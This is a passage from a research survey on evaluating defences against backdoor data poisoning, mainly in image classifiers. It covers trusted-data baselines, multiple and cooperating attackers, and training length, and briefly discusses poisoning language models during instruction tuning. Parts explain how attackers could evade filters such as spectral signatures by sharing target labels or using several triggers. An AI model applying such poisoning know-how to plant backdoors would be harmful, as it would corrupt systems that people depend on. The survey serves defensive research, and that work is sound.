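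Datta and colleagues in effect ran this control, under another name. Their agent indexing defence trains a separate model for each attacker on all the data except that attacker's. With only one attacker, that leaves just the defender's contribution, which was 40% of the pool. Their CIFAR-10 results for one attacker were:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| CutMix | 45.8% | 84.5% |
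| Agent augmentation | 7.4% | 78.9% |
| Agent indexing (defender's data only) | 4.5% | 87.6% |

Discarding 60% of the pool gave a lower ASR than agent augmentation did, and clean accuracy was nearly nine points higher. In this setting, the defender would have done better to keep the trusted images unmarked and discard the rest. The result might reverse with a smaller V_d, because a network trained on a few thousand images would probably be much less accurate.

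The last control, a run without an attack, matters because a defender often doesn't know whether the data is poisoned. *Trap and Replace* (2022) illustrates this with ABL, a defence that flags part of the training data as suspicious and trains the network to unlearn it. If the dataset is clean, everything ABL flags is clean, and unlearning it lowers accuracy. A filter that always removes a fixed number of images has the same weakness.

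In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) test this systematically. They train a "twin" of each poisoned network with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poison (at most ten images, too few to create a working backdoor), then apply the same defence to both. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, fine-tuning on clean data lowered the poisoned network's clean accuracy by 2.10 points but the twin's by only 0.13. The defence I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy by 5.70 points, more than it lowered the poisoned network's. ABL ruined 41 of 50 twins across several attacks. The usual measure of the damage a defence does, the drop in accuracy on a poisoned network, would have been misleading in all these cases.

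Abad and colleagues also recommend a run without an attack. They found that most of the 183 defence papers they reviewed did not discuss this.

### How results depend on the amount of trusted data

Researchers differ on how much trusted data a defender should have. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assumes none and describes this as common for defences that act before or during training. Some filters need trusted data, such as the detector in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), which uses 250 to 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

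Most of the evidence on how the amount of clean data affects defences comes from methods that repair a network after training, so it is only indirectly relevant to filtering and augmentation. It does show that the ranking of defences can change with the amount. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) tested five repair methods against BadNets on CIFAR-10. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, two methods greatly lowered the ASR and the other three barely changed it. More clean data helped all five remove the backdoor, but at 20% the paper's own method began to lose clean accuracy. The paper recommends that method only when the defender has less than 10%, and a variant otherwise. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) found the same loss of accuracy at 20% and above, whereas its own defence performed almost equally well with every amount of clean data.

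*NT-ML* (2025) reports a large lead over rival defences with 1% clean data, but a smaller one with 5% and 10%. A researcher who tested only one of these budgets could have concluded either that the method was far better or that the choice hardly mattered, depending on the budget. Some gaps are too large to attribute to the budget, though. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022), the proposed defence reached an ASR of 3.58% with 1% clean data, lower than any of three rivals achieved with 20%.

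The amount of clean data the defender has also affects how much a defence appears to reduce clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to networks with no backdoor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then trains the network further. Clean accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 when the defender had all of it. They conclude that accuracy losses from different papers are not comparable if the papers don't report the amount of clean data.

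Verifying even a small percentage of a large dataset can take a lot of work. According to *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), checking 1% of the ImageNet-6k dataset by hand would mean inspecting more than 78,000 images. The paper's attack uses 2,000 poisoned images to plant a backdoor that can target any class of ImageNet-1K, a smaller dataset. Removing the backdoor completely by fine-tuning took about 40% of the clean data, or 512,466 images. A defender who could verify that many images might reasonably train only on them.

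Two defenders may also have the same number of clean images but of different value. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares clean images the network has already trained on, held-back images from the same source, and images with brightness altered to simulate different lighting. It treats results with the images already used in training as an upper bound on what a repair method can achieve. Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic for someone who downloads a finished model, and suggest testing with new examples from the same distribution instead.

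A defender without trusted data can try to extract some from the pool. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gave repair methods either clean data equal to 5% of the training set or a subset that its own filter had selected from the whole poisoned pool. The selected subset could give better results than the clean data. This does not mean that selected images are as good as the same number of trusted ones, because a defender who can filter the entire pool has more data to choose from.

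### When the trusted data contain poison

Sifting makes mistakes, and so do people. Zeng and colleagues measured what happens when a few bad examples get into a defender's supposedly clean set. Besides the poison detector that failed after a single mistake, they tested four other defences:

| Defence | Bad examples in the trusted set | Measure | With a clean set | With a contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
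| I-BAU, which repairs a network | 8 in 1,000 | ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse, which also repairs a network | 30 in 1,000 | ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MNTD, which detects backdoored networks | 10 in 1,000 | Detection score (50 is chance) | 99.92 | 62.78 |
| MW-Net, which trains on data with wrong labels | 20 in 100 | Clean accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Without any defence, the ASR in the first two tests was 97.4%, so eight poisoned images in a thousand removed most of I-BAU's benefit. The result is relevant to augmentation because I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both put a trigger on some of the trusted images and train the network to give the correct label anyway. Zeng and colleagues think that poisoned images counteract this training more easily in I-BAU because it marks fewer images than Neural Cleanse. An augmentation defence that marks 24,000 images might tolerate more contamination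 than one that marks a few hundred, but none of these tests checked this.

A large defender share can also hide more poison. If 0.1% of the 48,000 trusted images in the 50% example were poisoned, that would be 48 images, not far short of the 66 that each acknowledged attacker contributes. A filter that exempts trusted images would leave all 48 in the training set, and a defender who trained on the trusted data alone would also include them. Chen, Liu and colleagues used about 50 poisoned samples to plant a backdoor in a much larger dataset. Zeng and colleagues note that some defences work with a clean set smaller than 1% of the training data, so a defender may be better off with a few hundred carefully checked images than with tens of thousands that are probably clean.

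## How should a comparison treat more than one attacker?

If strangers can contribute to a training pool, several attackers may poison it at once, each with their own trigger and target label and no knowledge of the others. Most of the comparisons so far involved a single attacker. Adding more can change the total amount of poison, the number of poisoned examples per attacker, and how well the attacks work without a defence. If a comparison changes all of these together, readers cannot tell which one affected the result.

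### How much poison each attacker adds

Datta and Shadbolt assume that N attackers supply equal parts of whatever the defender doesn't. If each attacker poisons a fraction p of their own contribution, one attacker's poison makes up this fraction of the whole pool:

ρ = (1 − V_d) × p / N

In their tests of defences, V_d is 0.8, p is 0.55 and N is 100. The pool has 60,000 images, of which the attackers supply 12,000. Each attacker supplies 120 images and poisons 66 of them. Each therefore poisons 0.11% of the pool, and together they poison 11%.

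In the formula, Datta and Shadbolt treat a contributor who doesn't attack as part of the defender. This is harmless when there is no defence, but it matters more when a defence uses trusted data, because a real defender can't know that another contributor's images are clean.

### Dividing a fixed amount of poison

In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta and colleagues gave the attackers 60% of the pool, regardless of the number of attackers, and set p to 0.2. The table shows the mean attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

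| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% (92.6%) | 45.4% (89.4%) | 22.3% (88.6%) | 12.7% (79.2%) | 9.3% (74.5%) |
| CutMix | 45.8% (84.5%) | 30.6% (85.2%) | 17.8% (82.0%) | 14.3% (78.9%) | 7.8% (72.7%) |
| Agent augmentation | 7.4% (78.9%) | 7.7% (77.4%) | 6.5% (78.5%) | 5.2% (76.2%) | 3.1% (71.0%) |
| Agent indexing | 4.5% (87.6%) | 7.4% (86.5%) | 3.7% (89.4%) | 2.1% (85.3%) | 2.2% (82.1%) |

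The top row shows the backfiring effect. Datta and colleagues describe the decline in ASR as linear, but up to ten attackers the ASR roughly halves when the number of attackers doubles, which is closer to inverse proportion.

The number of attackers also changes how good the defences look. CutMix lowered the ASR by 47 points with one attacker but by less than two with 100, and with ten attackers it was slightly worse than no defence. Agent augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 13.7 points with one attacker and by only 3.5 with 100, mainly because the undefended network had become so much less accurate. With 100 attackers, the ASR is so low without any defence that a good defence and a useless one get almost the same result.

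The experiment is also confounded because each attacker's share of the pool shrank as N grew. By the formula, a lone attacker had 7,200 poisoned images, while each of 100 attackers had 72. The attackers may have failed because they interfered with one another, because each had too few poisoned images, or for both reasons.

Interference is the more likely explanation for the early part of the decline, because two attackers would have had 3,600 poisoned images each, and the airplane attack succeeded 89.8% of the time with only 500. The cause is harder to identify with 100 attackers, because there was no control with a lone attacker who had 72 poisoned images in an otherwise clean pool.

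### Fixing each attacker's poison count

*Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* removes this confound by keeping each attacker's allocation the same regardless of the number of attackers. Datta and Shadbolt set the allocation according to the largest number of attackers they planned to test, which gave each attacker 264 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in the experiment below.

| Dataset | ASR, 1 attacker | Mean ASR, 100 attackers | Robust accuracy, 1 attacker | Robust accuracy, 100 attackers |
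|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100.0% | 27.5% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 98.1% | 12.3% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| STL-10 (photographs of objects) | 100.0% | 12.6% | 10.9% | 10.0% |

The attackers still did far worse together than alone, so the backfiring effect is not just a result of smaller shares. However, robust accuracy hardly changed. The network stopped giving the attackers' labels to triggered images, but it didn't start giving the correct ones. Such errors can still be harmful, as when a car misreads a stop sign, even if the attacker wanted a different mistake.

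This design creates the opposite problem, because the total amount of poison now rises with N:

| Attackers | Each, total held fixed | All together | Each, count held fixed | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 264 | 264 |
| 10 | 720 | 7,200 | 264 | 2,640 |
| 100 | 72 | 7,200 | 264 | 26,400 |

With 100 attackers, 44% of the pool is poisoned, and most of the poisoned examples have wrong labels. That many wrong labels could disrupt training even without triggers. No design can fix both the number of poisoned examples per attacker and the total while the number of attackers changes, so a careful study would run one design that fixes each and report both counts.

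The CIFAR-10 accuracy published for 100 attackers does not fit these counts. The network scored 84.6% on the defender's validation set, which includes poisoned images with the attackers' labels. If 44% of that set was poisoned and the network gave only 12% of the poisoned images the attackers' labels, it couldn't have scored more than about 61%. Datta and Shadbolt attribute the high score to a small poison rate. Either the training pool or the validation set may therefore have contained less poison than their appendix implies.

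### Why attackers might interfere with one another

Datta and Shadbolt offer two theorems to explain the backfiring effect. According to Theorem 1, as N grows without limit, the network becomes equally likely to assign a triggered image to any class. Each attacker's success rate then tends to 1/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, this limit is 10%.

The proof has three steps:

1. Treat a triggered image as clean features plus a perturbation ε, and split the training loss into a part for each.
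2. Conclude that training also splits, with some updates responding to the clean features and others to the triggers.
3. Argue that with endlessly many independent triggers ε is effectively random, so the network's response to a trigger is random too.

Splitting the loss works for the simple linear model in one of the paper's lemmas, but not for a deep network, which combines its inputs in ways that don't separate. The last step also has a gap, because its supporting lemma shows only that adding a perturbation to a random variable gives another random variable, not that all ten labels are equally likely.

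The theorem also assumes, without stating it, that the attackers want different labels. If they all chose "bird", a network would probably learn that triggered images are birds. The paper's experiments, described below, confirm this. The limit also predicts some of the measured values poorly, since 100 attackers on MNIST still averaged 27.5%.

Theorem 2 assumes that each backdoor needs its own small subnetwork, and that training adds a subnetwork only if this lowers the total loss. A network of limited size would then have room for only a few backdoors, unless several triggers could share a subnetwork.

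Datta and Shadbolt acknowledge that limited network capacity doesn't explain their results on network size, and conclude that collisions between similar triggers matter more. If capacity were the problem, larger networks should hold more backdoors, but the mean ASR fell below 40% with only five attackers at every size they tested, from about 16,000 to 129 million parameters. They also cite earlier work in which a backdoor occupied 0.05% of a network. At that size, 100 backdoors would need just 5% of it.

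Collisions are plausible because each of the paper's triggers replaces a random set of pixels, typically 55% of the image, with random colours. Any two triggers overlap a good deal, and both make a picture look like static. A network trained on a hundred such triggers with conflicting labels may fail to learn to tell them apart.

To test this, Datta and Shadbolt also generated triggers that were as different from one another as possible. If collisions were the whole problem, these should have worked better, but the mean ASR with 100 attackers was only 10.0%. The new triggers may simply have been too weak to work at all. Robust accuracy in that test was 58.2%, so they disturbed the images much less than the random triggers did. Datta and Shadbolt confirm that the random triggers work for a lone attacker, but they report no such check for the new ones.

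### What the average conceals

A mean ASR of 10% could come from 100 attackers who each succeed a tenth of the time, or from ten who always succeed and 90 who never do. *Low-Loss Subspace Compression* contains a clear case of the second. Datta and Shadbolt measured ASR for 25 combinations of poison rate and trigger density. A lone attacker's ASR ranged from 11.5% to 100%, but the mean never exceeded 30% with ten attackers or 15.2% with 100.

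In several of the tests with 100 attackers, the mean was 8% with a standard deviation of 27.3 points. This is the largest standard deviation possible with that mean, and it occurs only if eight attackers always succeed and the other 92 never do.

These tests used triggers that replaced the entire image, so all of an attacker's test images were identical and the network had to give them the same label. If the attackers chose their targets at random, about a tenth of them would get the label they wanted by chance, and the mean success rate would be near 10% even if the network labelled every trigger "frog". A mean close to 1/|Y| is therefore weak evidence for the claim in Theorem 1 that the network's labels are random.

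The spread was also wide with less extreme triggers. In the 2021 tests by Datta and colleagues, CutMix reduced the mean ASR of 100 attackers to 7.8%, but the standard deviation was 18.7 points, so some attackers must have done much better than the mean. A defender needs to know how well the most successful attacker did, or how many attackers exceeded some ASR threshold.

### Attackers who share a target label

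Everything so far assumes the attackers don't cooperate. Datta and Shadbolt also tested attackers who agree on a target label but keep their own triggers. Each attacker's poison made up about 0.5% of the pool. The figures below are mean ASRs, and those for five attackers are averages of the individual results in the paper.

| Attackers | Pixels covered by the trigger | Defence | Five different labels | 40% of attackers share a label | All share one label |
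|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | None | 14.6% | 17.5% | 38.2% |
| 5 | 55% | None | 6.6% | 20.5% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 95% | None | 31.3% | 19.4% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 55% | None | 20.4% | 30.8% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 55% | Adversarial training with triggers | 15.4% | 18.1% | 27.4% |

When all 100 attackers targeted the same label, their attacks almost always succeeded. Their poison made up about half the pool, and all of it had similar static and the same label, so they were in effect a single attacker with 30,000 images. The similarity between their triggers seems to have been important. Five cooperating attackers using sparser triggers, which overlap less, had a success rate of only 38.2%. When the triggers were designed to be as different as possible, even 100 attackers with a shared label averaged only 23.8%.

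Results in the earlier paper suggest the opposite. Datta and colleagues had five attackers all target the label "bird", with success rates between 3.3% and 18.3%. Those triggers were much sparser, which might explain the failure. But when all five raised their poison rate to 0.9, which in that experiment also made the triggers larger and denser, they did even worse, at 6.7% to 8.3%. By the formula, over half of the pool would then have been noisy images labelled "bird", so it is strange that the network didn't learn to classify noisy images as birds.

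The same paper has two results for four attackers who share the label "bird" and a poison rate of 0.2. One table gives success rates of 12% to 14%, and the other gives 45% to 53%. The attackers' random triggers may have differed, but a gap of more than 30 points under the same stated settings suggests that one run is not enough to measure the effect of cooperation.

The defence in the last row of the table, which trains on the defender's own random triggers, greatly reduced the advantage of sharing a label. Datta and Shadbolt conclude that attackers who expect a defence would do better not to coordinate their labels. But their calculation averages the results for random triggers with those for the triggers that performed badly throughout, and attackers could avoid the bad triggers. With random triggers, sharing a label was still the attackers' best option against this defence, at 27.4% compared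 with 15.4%. Datta and Shadbolt acknowledge that 27.4% is the most the attackers could achieve.

Cooperation between attackers may be a bigger problem for filters, although the paper didn't test any filters against it. Suppose 100 attackers each have 66 poisons. If they choose labels at random, about 11% of each class is poisoned. If they all choose "bird", their 6,600 poisons outnumber the 5,340 or so clean images in that class. Meta-Sift relies on poisons being a minority in every class, and the spectral filter also loses its signal when about half of a class is poisoned. A filter could therefore do well when attackers choose labels at random and fail completely when the same attackers, with the same number of poisons, agree on one label.

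### How the defences were tested

In their main comparison of defences, Datta and Shadbolt used 66 poisons per attacker and either one or 100 attackers. They tested CutMix, adversarial training with triggers, spectral signatures and activation clustering, and applied the 50% rule to the augmentation defences. The attacks were BadNets with random triggers and a clean-label attack that makes an image's true content harder to learn, so that the network relies more on the trigger.

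They plot the results instead of tabulating them. In the text, they conclude that the defences became less effective as the number of attackers rose, and that some defences raised the attackers' collective success above what it was with no defence.

In the experiment on shared labels, adversarial training with triggers raised the mean ASR from 6.6% to 15.4% when five attackers wanted different labels. Most of the increase came from one attacker, whose success rose from 9.9% to 47.5%. The defence may have weakened some triggers more than others, leaving the remaining ones with less competition. A filter could have the same effect if it caught most of the attackers and missed one. The experiment shows that a defence that works against a single attacker can help an attacker who has rivals, but it used only one set of five triggers, so the size of the increase may not be typical.

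### Telling the filter how many attackers there are

If each attacker adds a fixed number of poisons, the total grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and a spectral filter that removes a fixed number of images would catch a shrinking share of the poisons. Datta and Shadbolt therefore removed 5 images for one attacker and 500 for 100. They kept the same ratio in *Low-Loss Subspace Compression*, which compares defences against two, five and ten attackers, so they removed 50 images for ten.

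This scaling makes sense only if the total amount of poison grows. In that later paper, Datta and Shadbolt set V_d to 0.1 and p to 0.4. The formula gives 21,600 poisoned images in total, however many attackers there are. Unless they held each attacker's count fixed, as in the earlier work, the filter removed ten times as many images to deal with the same amount of poison. They don't say whether they did.

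A real defender would rarely know N. A company that buys data from ten suppliers knows that at most ten are attackers, but not whether there are zero, one or ten. Someone who scrapes the web doesn't have even that limit, and one person can open many accounts.

A filter performs badly if the defender misjudges the number of attackers. Suppose the filter removes the chosen number of images from each of the ten classes. A defender who prepares for 100 attackers but faces one would discard at least 4,934 clean images to catch 66 poisons. A defender who prepares for one but faces 100 would catch at most 50 of 6,600 poisons.

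Scaling the removal count therefore gives the filter information that the augmentation defences did not receive. Adversarial training with triggers used 20 defensive triggers in both papers, regardless of N. It would be fairer to choose the filter's setting before varying N, or to use a filter that estimates the amount of poison from the data. The scaled version could still be useful as a separate result showing how much the filter would gain if the defender knew N.

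More attackers can also make filtering harder in a way that changing the number of examples removed can't fix. Hayase and colleagues found that one attacker can evade the spectral filter by using two marks. Ten attackers who target the same class could have the same effect without planning it. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups, but a class targeted by ten attackers might contain eleven, with one group of clean examples and one for each attacker.

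### Using each contributor's identity

Agent indexing, which uses a separate network for each contributor, does well in the 2021 table because it has information the other defences don't. When a contributor later submits an image, the defender runs it through the network trained without that contributor's data. An attacker's trigger should then have no effect, because the other attackers' triggers are different.

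The defender must know who supplied each training image and who is submitting each new one. That might be realistic for a consortium of hospitals, but not for a public website. With 100 contributors, the defence also needs 100 networks, while the other defences in the table need only one. Datta and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know who submitted an image could guess by comparing it with each contribution, but their experiments assume the defender knows the identities.

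The defence also fails if two attackers cooperate by sharing a trigger and a label, because the network that excludes one attacker's data still includes the other's. A single attacker could do the same with two accounts.

The accuracy figures should be treated with some caution. With 100 attackers, each network trains on 99.4% of the undefended network's training pool, yet its clean accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 74.5% for the undefended network. Leaving out 0.6% of the data should hardly matter, so something else must account for most of the difference, such as variation between training runs or a different training set-up.

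In *Low-Loss Subspace Compression*, Datta and Shadbolt extend this idea by training the networks side by side from the same starting point and penalising them for drifting apart, so that the defender can use a single network at the centre of the group. The defender no longer needs to know who submitted a new image, but must still know who contributed the training data.

### One attacker with several triggers

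A single attacker can also plant several triggers, which usually helps the attacker. The attack in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) uses several triggers for several target labels, and each trigger activates its own backdoor independently. A network can therefore hold several backdoors with different targets, which is further evidence against a simple limit on capacity. A single attacker can plan the triggers so that they don't conflict, unlike separate attackers who don't coordinate.

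*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) examines how triggers interact. Triggers can coexist, one can overwrite another, or one can activate a backdoor planted with a different trigger. The paper claims to be the first study of these effects and notes that earlier work on multiple triggers rarely tested defences systematically.

Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, build on that work. They planted two to eight triggers of different types, including small patches, faint stripes and warped images, all with the same target label. Without a defence, the ASR ranged from 94.2% to 99.8%. Adding triggers strengthened the backdoor's signal inside the network, the opposite of what happened with independent attackers who wanted different labels.

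Each trigger poisons its own fraction p of the training set, so the total amount of poison grows with the number of triggers. Eight triggers at 10% each would poison 80% of the set. Poisoning that much data would be nearly impossible in most real pools, but the tests also included rates of 1% per trigger.

Spectral signatures left an ASR of 12.4% to 18.2%, depending on the network. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a single direction per class. Their own defence compares the network's responses to clean and triggered images, finds the 18 directions that differ most, and suppresses them when the model is in use, rather than filtering the training data. It left an ASR of 1.3% to 2.6% on the same four networks.

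The defender needs examples of the attacker's triggers for this, which the paper calls a near-oracle assumption. The comparison is fairer than most in one respect, because every rival defence had access to the same clean and triggered images. Spectral signatures can make little use of such examples, though, so the defences didn't benefit equally. When the defender had examples of only four trigger types, the ASR was 2.14% on the other four and 0.85% on the known ones.

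The accuracy figures are hard to accept as they stand. The paper reports a clean accuracy of 99.1% for one backdoored network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, several points above the undefended networks in the other studies discussed here. On the paper's own validation data, the same type of network reached about 94% after the defence.

### Choosing which attacks to run

Datta and Shadbolt recommend a pool of many independent attackers, such as 100, as a standard baseline. They suggest that if several attackers are likely, a defender may not need strong defences against backdoors. This relies too much on the attackers not cooperating. A defender cannot stop them from agreeing on a label, and one person with 100 accounts would have good reason to use the same label throughout.

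Many-attacker tests are still useful alongside tests with one attacker. With the figures from their comparison of defences, four attacks would separate the main effects:

| Attackers | Poisons each | Total poisons | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 66 | One |
| 1 | 6,600 | 6,600 | One |
| 100 | 66 | 6,600 | Chosen at random |
| 100 | 66 | 6,600 | One, shared by all |

The random-label and shared-label attacks differ only in whether the attackers agree on a label, so comparing them shows the effect of agreement. Comparing the shared-label attack with the lone attacker who has 6,600 poisons shows whether 100 triggers work as well as one. The run with a lone attacker who has 66 poisons shows what each of the 100 could achieve without rivals, provided that the other 99 contributors supply clean images.

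Each defence should face all four attacks with the same settings, and each attack also needs a run with no defence. If the undefended ASR with random labels is already about 10%, that attack can show that a defence makes matters worse, but it is little help in judging which of two defences is better. The lone attacker and the shared-label group leave much more room for defences to differ.

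## How long should each model be trained, and when should training stop?

The same defence can give different results on the same poisoned data depending on how long the model is trained. Jin and colleagues saw this when they doubled the final training run from 100 epochs (passes through the training set) to 200. Spectral signatures kept the attack's success rate below 1% in only one of 24 tests with 100 epochs, but in nine with 200. The results for the other defences changed little.

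Training length matters because a network learns poisoned and clean examples at different speeds. Stopping early can prevent a backdoor that forms slowly, but not one that forms in the first few epochs.

### How quickly networks learn poisoned examples

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks and tracked the average training loss on poisoned and clean images. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster for stronger attacks and at higher poison rates. This fits the airplane example, where the mark gave the model an easy way to fit the poisoned labels. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned examples to work.

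The loss fell more slowly for the other three attacks. One of them, SIG, adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images, and the other two manipulate the network's internal features. But the loss fell quickly for another clean-label attack, so correct labels don't by themselves make poisons slow to learn. The loss is also harder to interpret when labels are correct, because a network can learn to label a marked image of a bird as a bird without using the mark.

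Wu and colleagues also found that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, but in some BadNets cases the loss on poisoned images was no lower.

Optimised poisons can be much less visible. *MetaPoison* (2020) plots 72 training runs under its targeted poisoning attack at each of three poisoning levels. Training accuracy rose at the same rate at every level, and the paper concludes that nobody could detect the poisoning from the training or validation curves. The attack's own loss, which measures how far the network is from giving the chosen image the attacker's label, did separate into three levels as training continued. Yang and colleagues similarly found that, against gradient matching, dropping the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed many clean images and missed most of the poisons that mattered. Both results concern targeted poisoning, so they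 are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

Some language models learn poisons more slowly than clean data, even when the labels are wrong. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), an attack using the phrase "James Bond" succeeded 21.4% of the time after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. Stopping after two epochs lowered validation accuracy by 4.5 points. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) finds the same pattern in a sentiment classifier, and recommends early stopping as a moderate defence that requires no knowledge of the attack.

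The 2023 paper attributes the slow learning to the poisons being outliers. Another possible reason is that these models had already learned a lot about language before the poisoned training, so they learned the ordinary task faster. Li and colleagues trained their image networks from scratch. Stopping before the backdoor formed would have meant stopping after an epoch or two, when the networks were probably still poor at their main task.

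### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues turn the difference in speed into a defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which runs for 100 epochs:

1. For the first 20 epochs, try to keep the loss on each example from falling below a threshold γ, set at 0.5. If the loss ℓ on an example drops below γ, reverse the training signal for that example so that its loss rises again. The training objective for each example is sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ.
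2. Flag the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. The loss on poisons tends to fall so fast that it gets past the threshold anyway.
3. For the other 80 epochs, train normally on the unflagged examples while raising the loss on the flagged ones, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why simply deleting the images with the lowest loss after about five epochs fails. Individual poisons can have a high loss even when the average loss is low, and some attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisons. If the defender waits until after epoch 20, many clean images also have a low loss. Without the threshold, the flagged set contained far more clean images.

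Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. Ordinary augmentation may explain part of this. Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without augmentation because it weakens backdoors, but they used random crops, flips and blacked-out patches with all the defences.

One of their experiments also shows why most filtering defences have to train a new network from scratch. They flagged and discarded 20% of a dataset poisoned with BadNets. Training the existing network further on the remaining images left an ASR of 99.1%, because it had already learned the backdoor. Training a new network on the same images gave an ASR of 11.2%.

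EPIC, Yang and colleagues' filter, never restarts training. It doesn't need to against gradient matching, because the important poisons stand out before they take effect. But EPIC drops no examples for the first 10 to 30 epochs, depending on the setting. A patch that the network learns in two epochs would probably be well established by then.

### The same defences after 40 and 200 epochs

Yang and colleagues tested several defences against gradient matching at two training lengths:

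| Defence | Attack success, 40 epochs | Attack success, 200 epochs | Clean accuracy, 40 epochs | Clean accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 10% | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 11% | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 2% | 70.3% | 80.7% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7% | 2.3% | 90.9% | 92.5% |

With longer training, the undefended attack became much stronger, but spectral signatures also became more effective. This defence trains a network twice, and the timings suggest that both runs were longer, so the first network may have learned features that better separated poisoned examples from clean ones. Activation clustering went from eight points ahead of spectral signatures to one point behind. A one-point gap is too small to rank the two defences, but activation clustering's original lead clearly depended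 on the short schedule.

The 200-epoch results include no augmentation defence. Adversarial training against poisons did very well at 40 epochs, but Yang and colleagues considered it too slow to run for longer. A slow defence can therefore be tested only on short training runs, where this attack is weaker.

The 40-epoch and 200-epoch runs also use different learning-rate schedules. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network, starts at 0.1 in both. The short run divides it by ten at epochs 25 and 35, and the long run does so at epochs 100 and 150. At epoch 40, the rate is therefore 0.001 in the short run and still 0.1 in the long one. Stopping the long run there could give quite a different network from the one the short run produces, so a comparison needs to report the learning-rate schedule as well as the number of epochs.

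### Four ways to decide when to stop

Researchers can train every model for the same number of epochs or gradient steps, or they can stop training each one when its loss converges or when its accuracy on trusted validation data no longer improves.

**A fixed number of epochs** gives smaller datasets fewer training steps. In the checkerboard test by Geiping and colleagues, the spectral filter probably left 12,500 of 50,000 images. With batches of 128, 40 epochs would be 3,920 steps for the filtered network and 15,640 for one trained with CutMix. The extra steps favour augmentation on clean accuracy, especially if it adds examples. A short schedule can also make any defence that slows learning look better than it is, because training may end before the network has learned the backdoor.

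**A fixed number of gradient steps** favours filters on clean accuracy. The filtered network in this example would train for about 160 epochs instead of 40. But it would also train about 160 times on any poison the filter missed, which could strengthen the backdoor.

**Stopping at convergence** helps defences that learn slowly, such as mixup and CutMix, because a fixed schedule might cut them off too soon. But the training loss means something different when labels are mixed. If a label is 75% bird and 25% truck, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classifiers) is

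−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.56.

Even a perfect network can't bring the loss on CutMix's mixed labels close to zero, as it can with ordinary labels. A rule that stopped training at a loss of 0.1 would therefore work for an undefended network but might never stop one trained with CutMix. It is better to train until the loss on unmixed images stops improving. Training to convergence also gives slow poisons time to take effect, which makes the test harder for every defence.

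**Stopping on trusted validation data** is closest to what a careful defender would do. It favours defences whose clean accuracy levels off early when the poison takes effect late. It offers little protection against a patch that the network learns in two epochs, because a backdoor barely changes clean accuracy. It also uses up trusted images, which leaves fewer for a defence that puts triggers on them. The validation set can't be too small. With 1,000 images and 92% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so noise could easily look like the end of improvement.

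Any stopping rule will favour some defences over others. A reasonable compromise is to train the model under each defence until its accuracy on the same trusted images levels off, with a generous upper limit on training length, and to report the number of steps. Repeating the comparison at a second training length would show whether the ranking depends on the stopping rule.

### What the multi-attacker papers did

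In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta and colleagues trained every network for 50 epochs with a batch size of 32, after finding that these settings gave high training and test accuracy. This is simple to reproduce, but 50 epochs may not suit every defence equally well.

In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt instead used batches of 128 and stopped training when the loss converged, after about 30 epochs. They sensibly wanted training to converge consistently on different datasets, including those enlarged or altered by a defence. They also say that the stopping point depends on the number of attackers and the structure of the pool. Two results in the same table may therefore come from different amounts of training, and readers can't check this from the single figure of "about 30".

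The two protocols differ more in training steps than in epochs. On a training set of 48,000 images, 50 epochs with batches of 32 would take 75,000 steps, while 30 epochs with batches of 128 would take 11,250.

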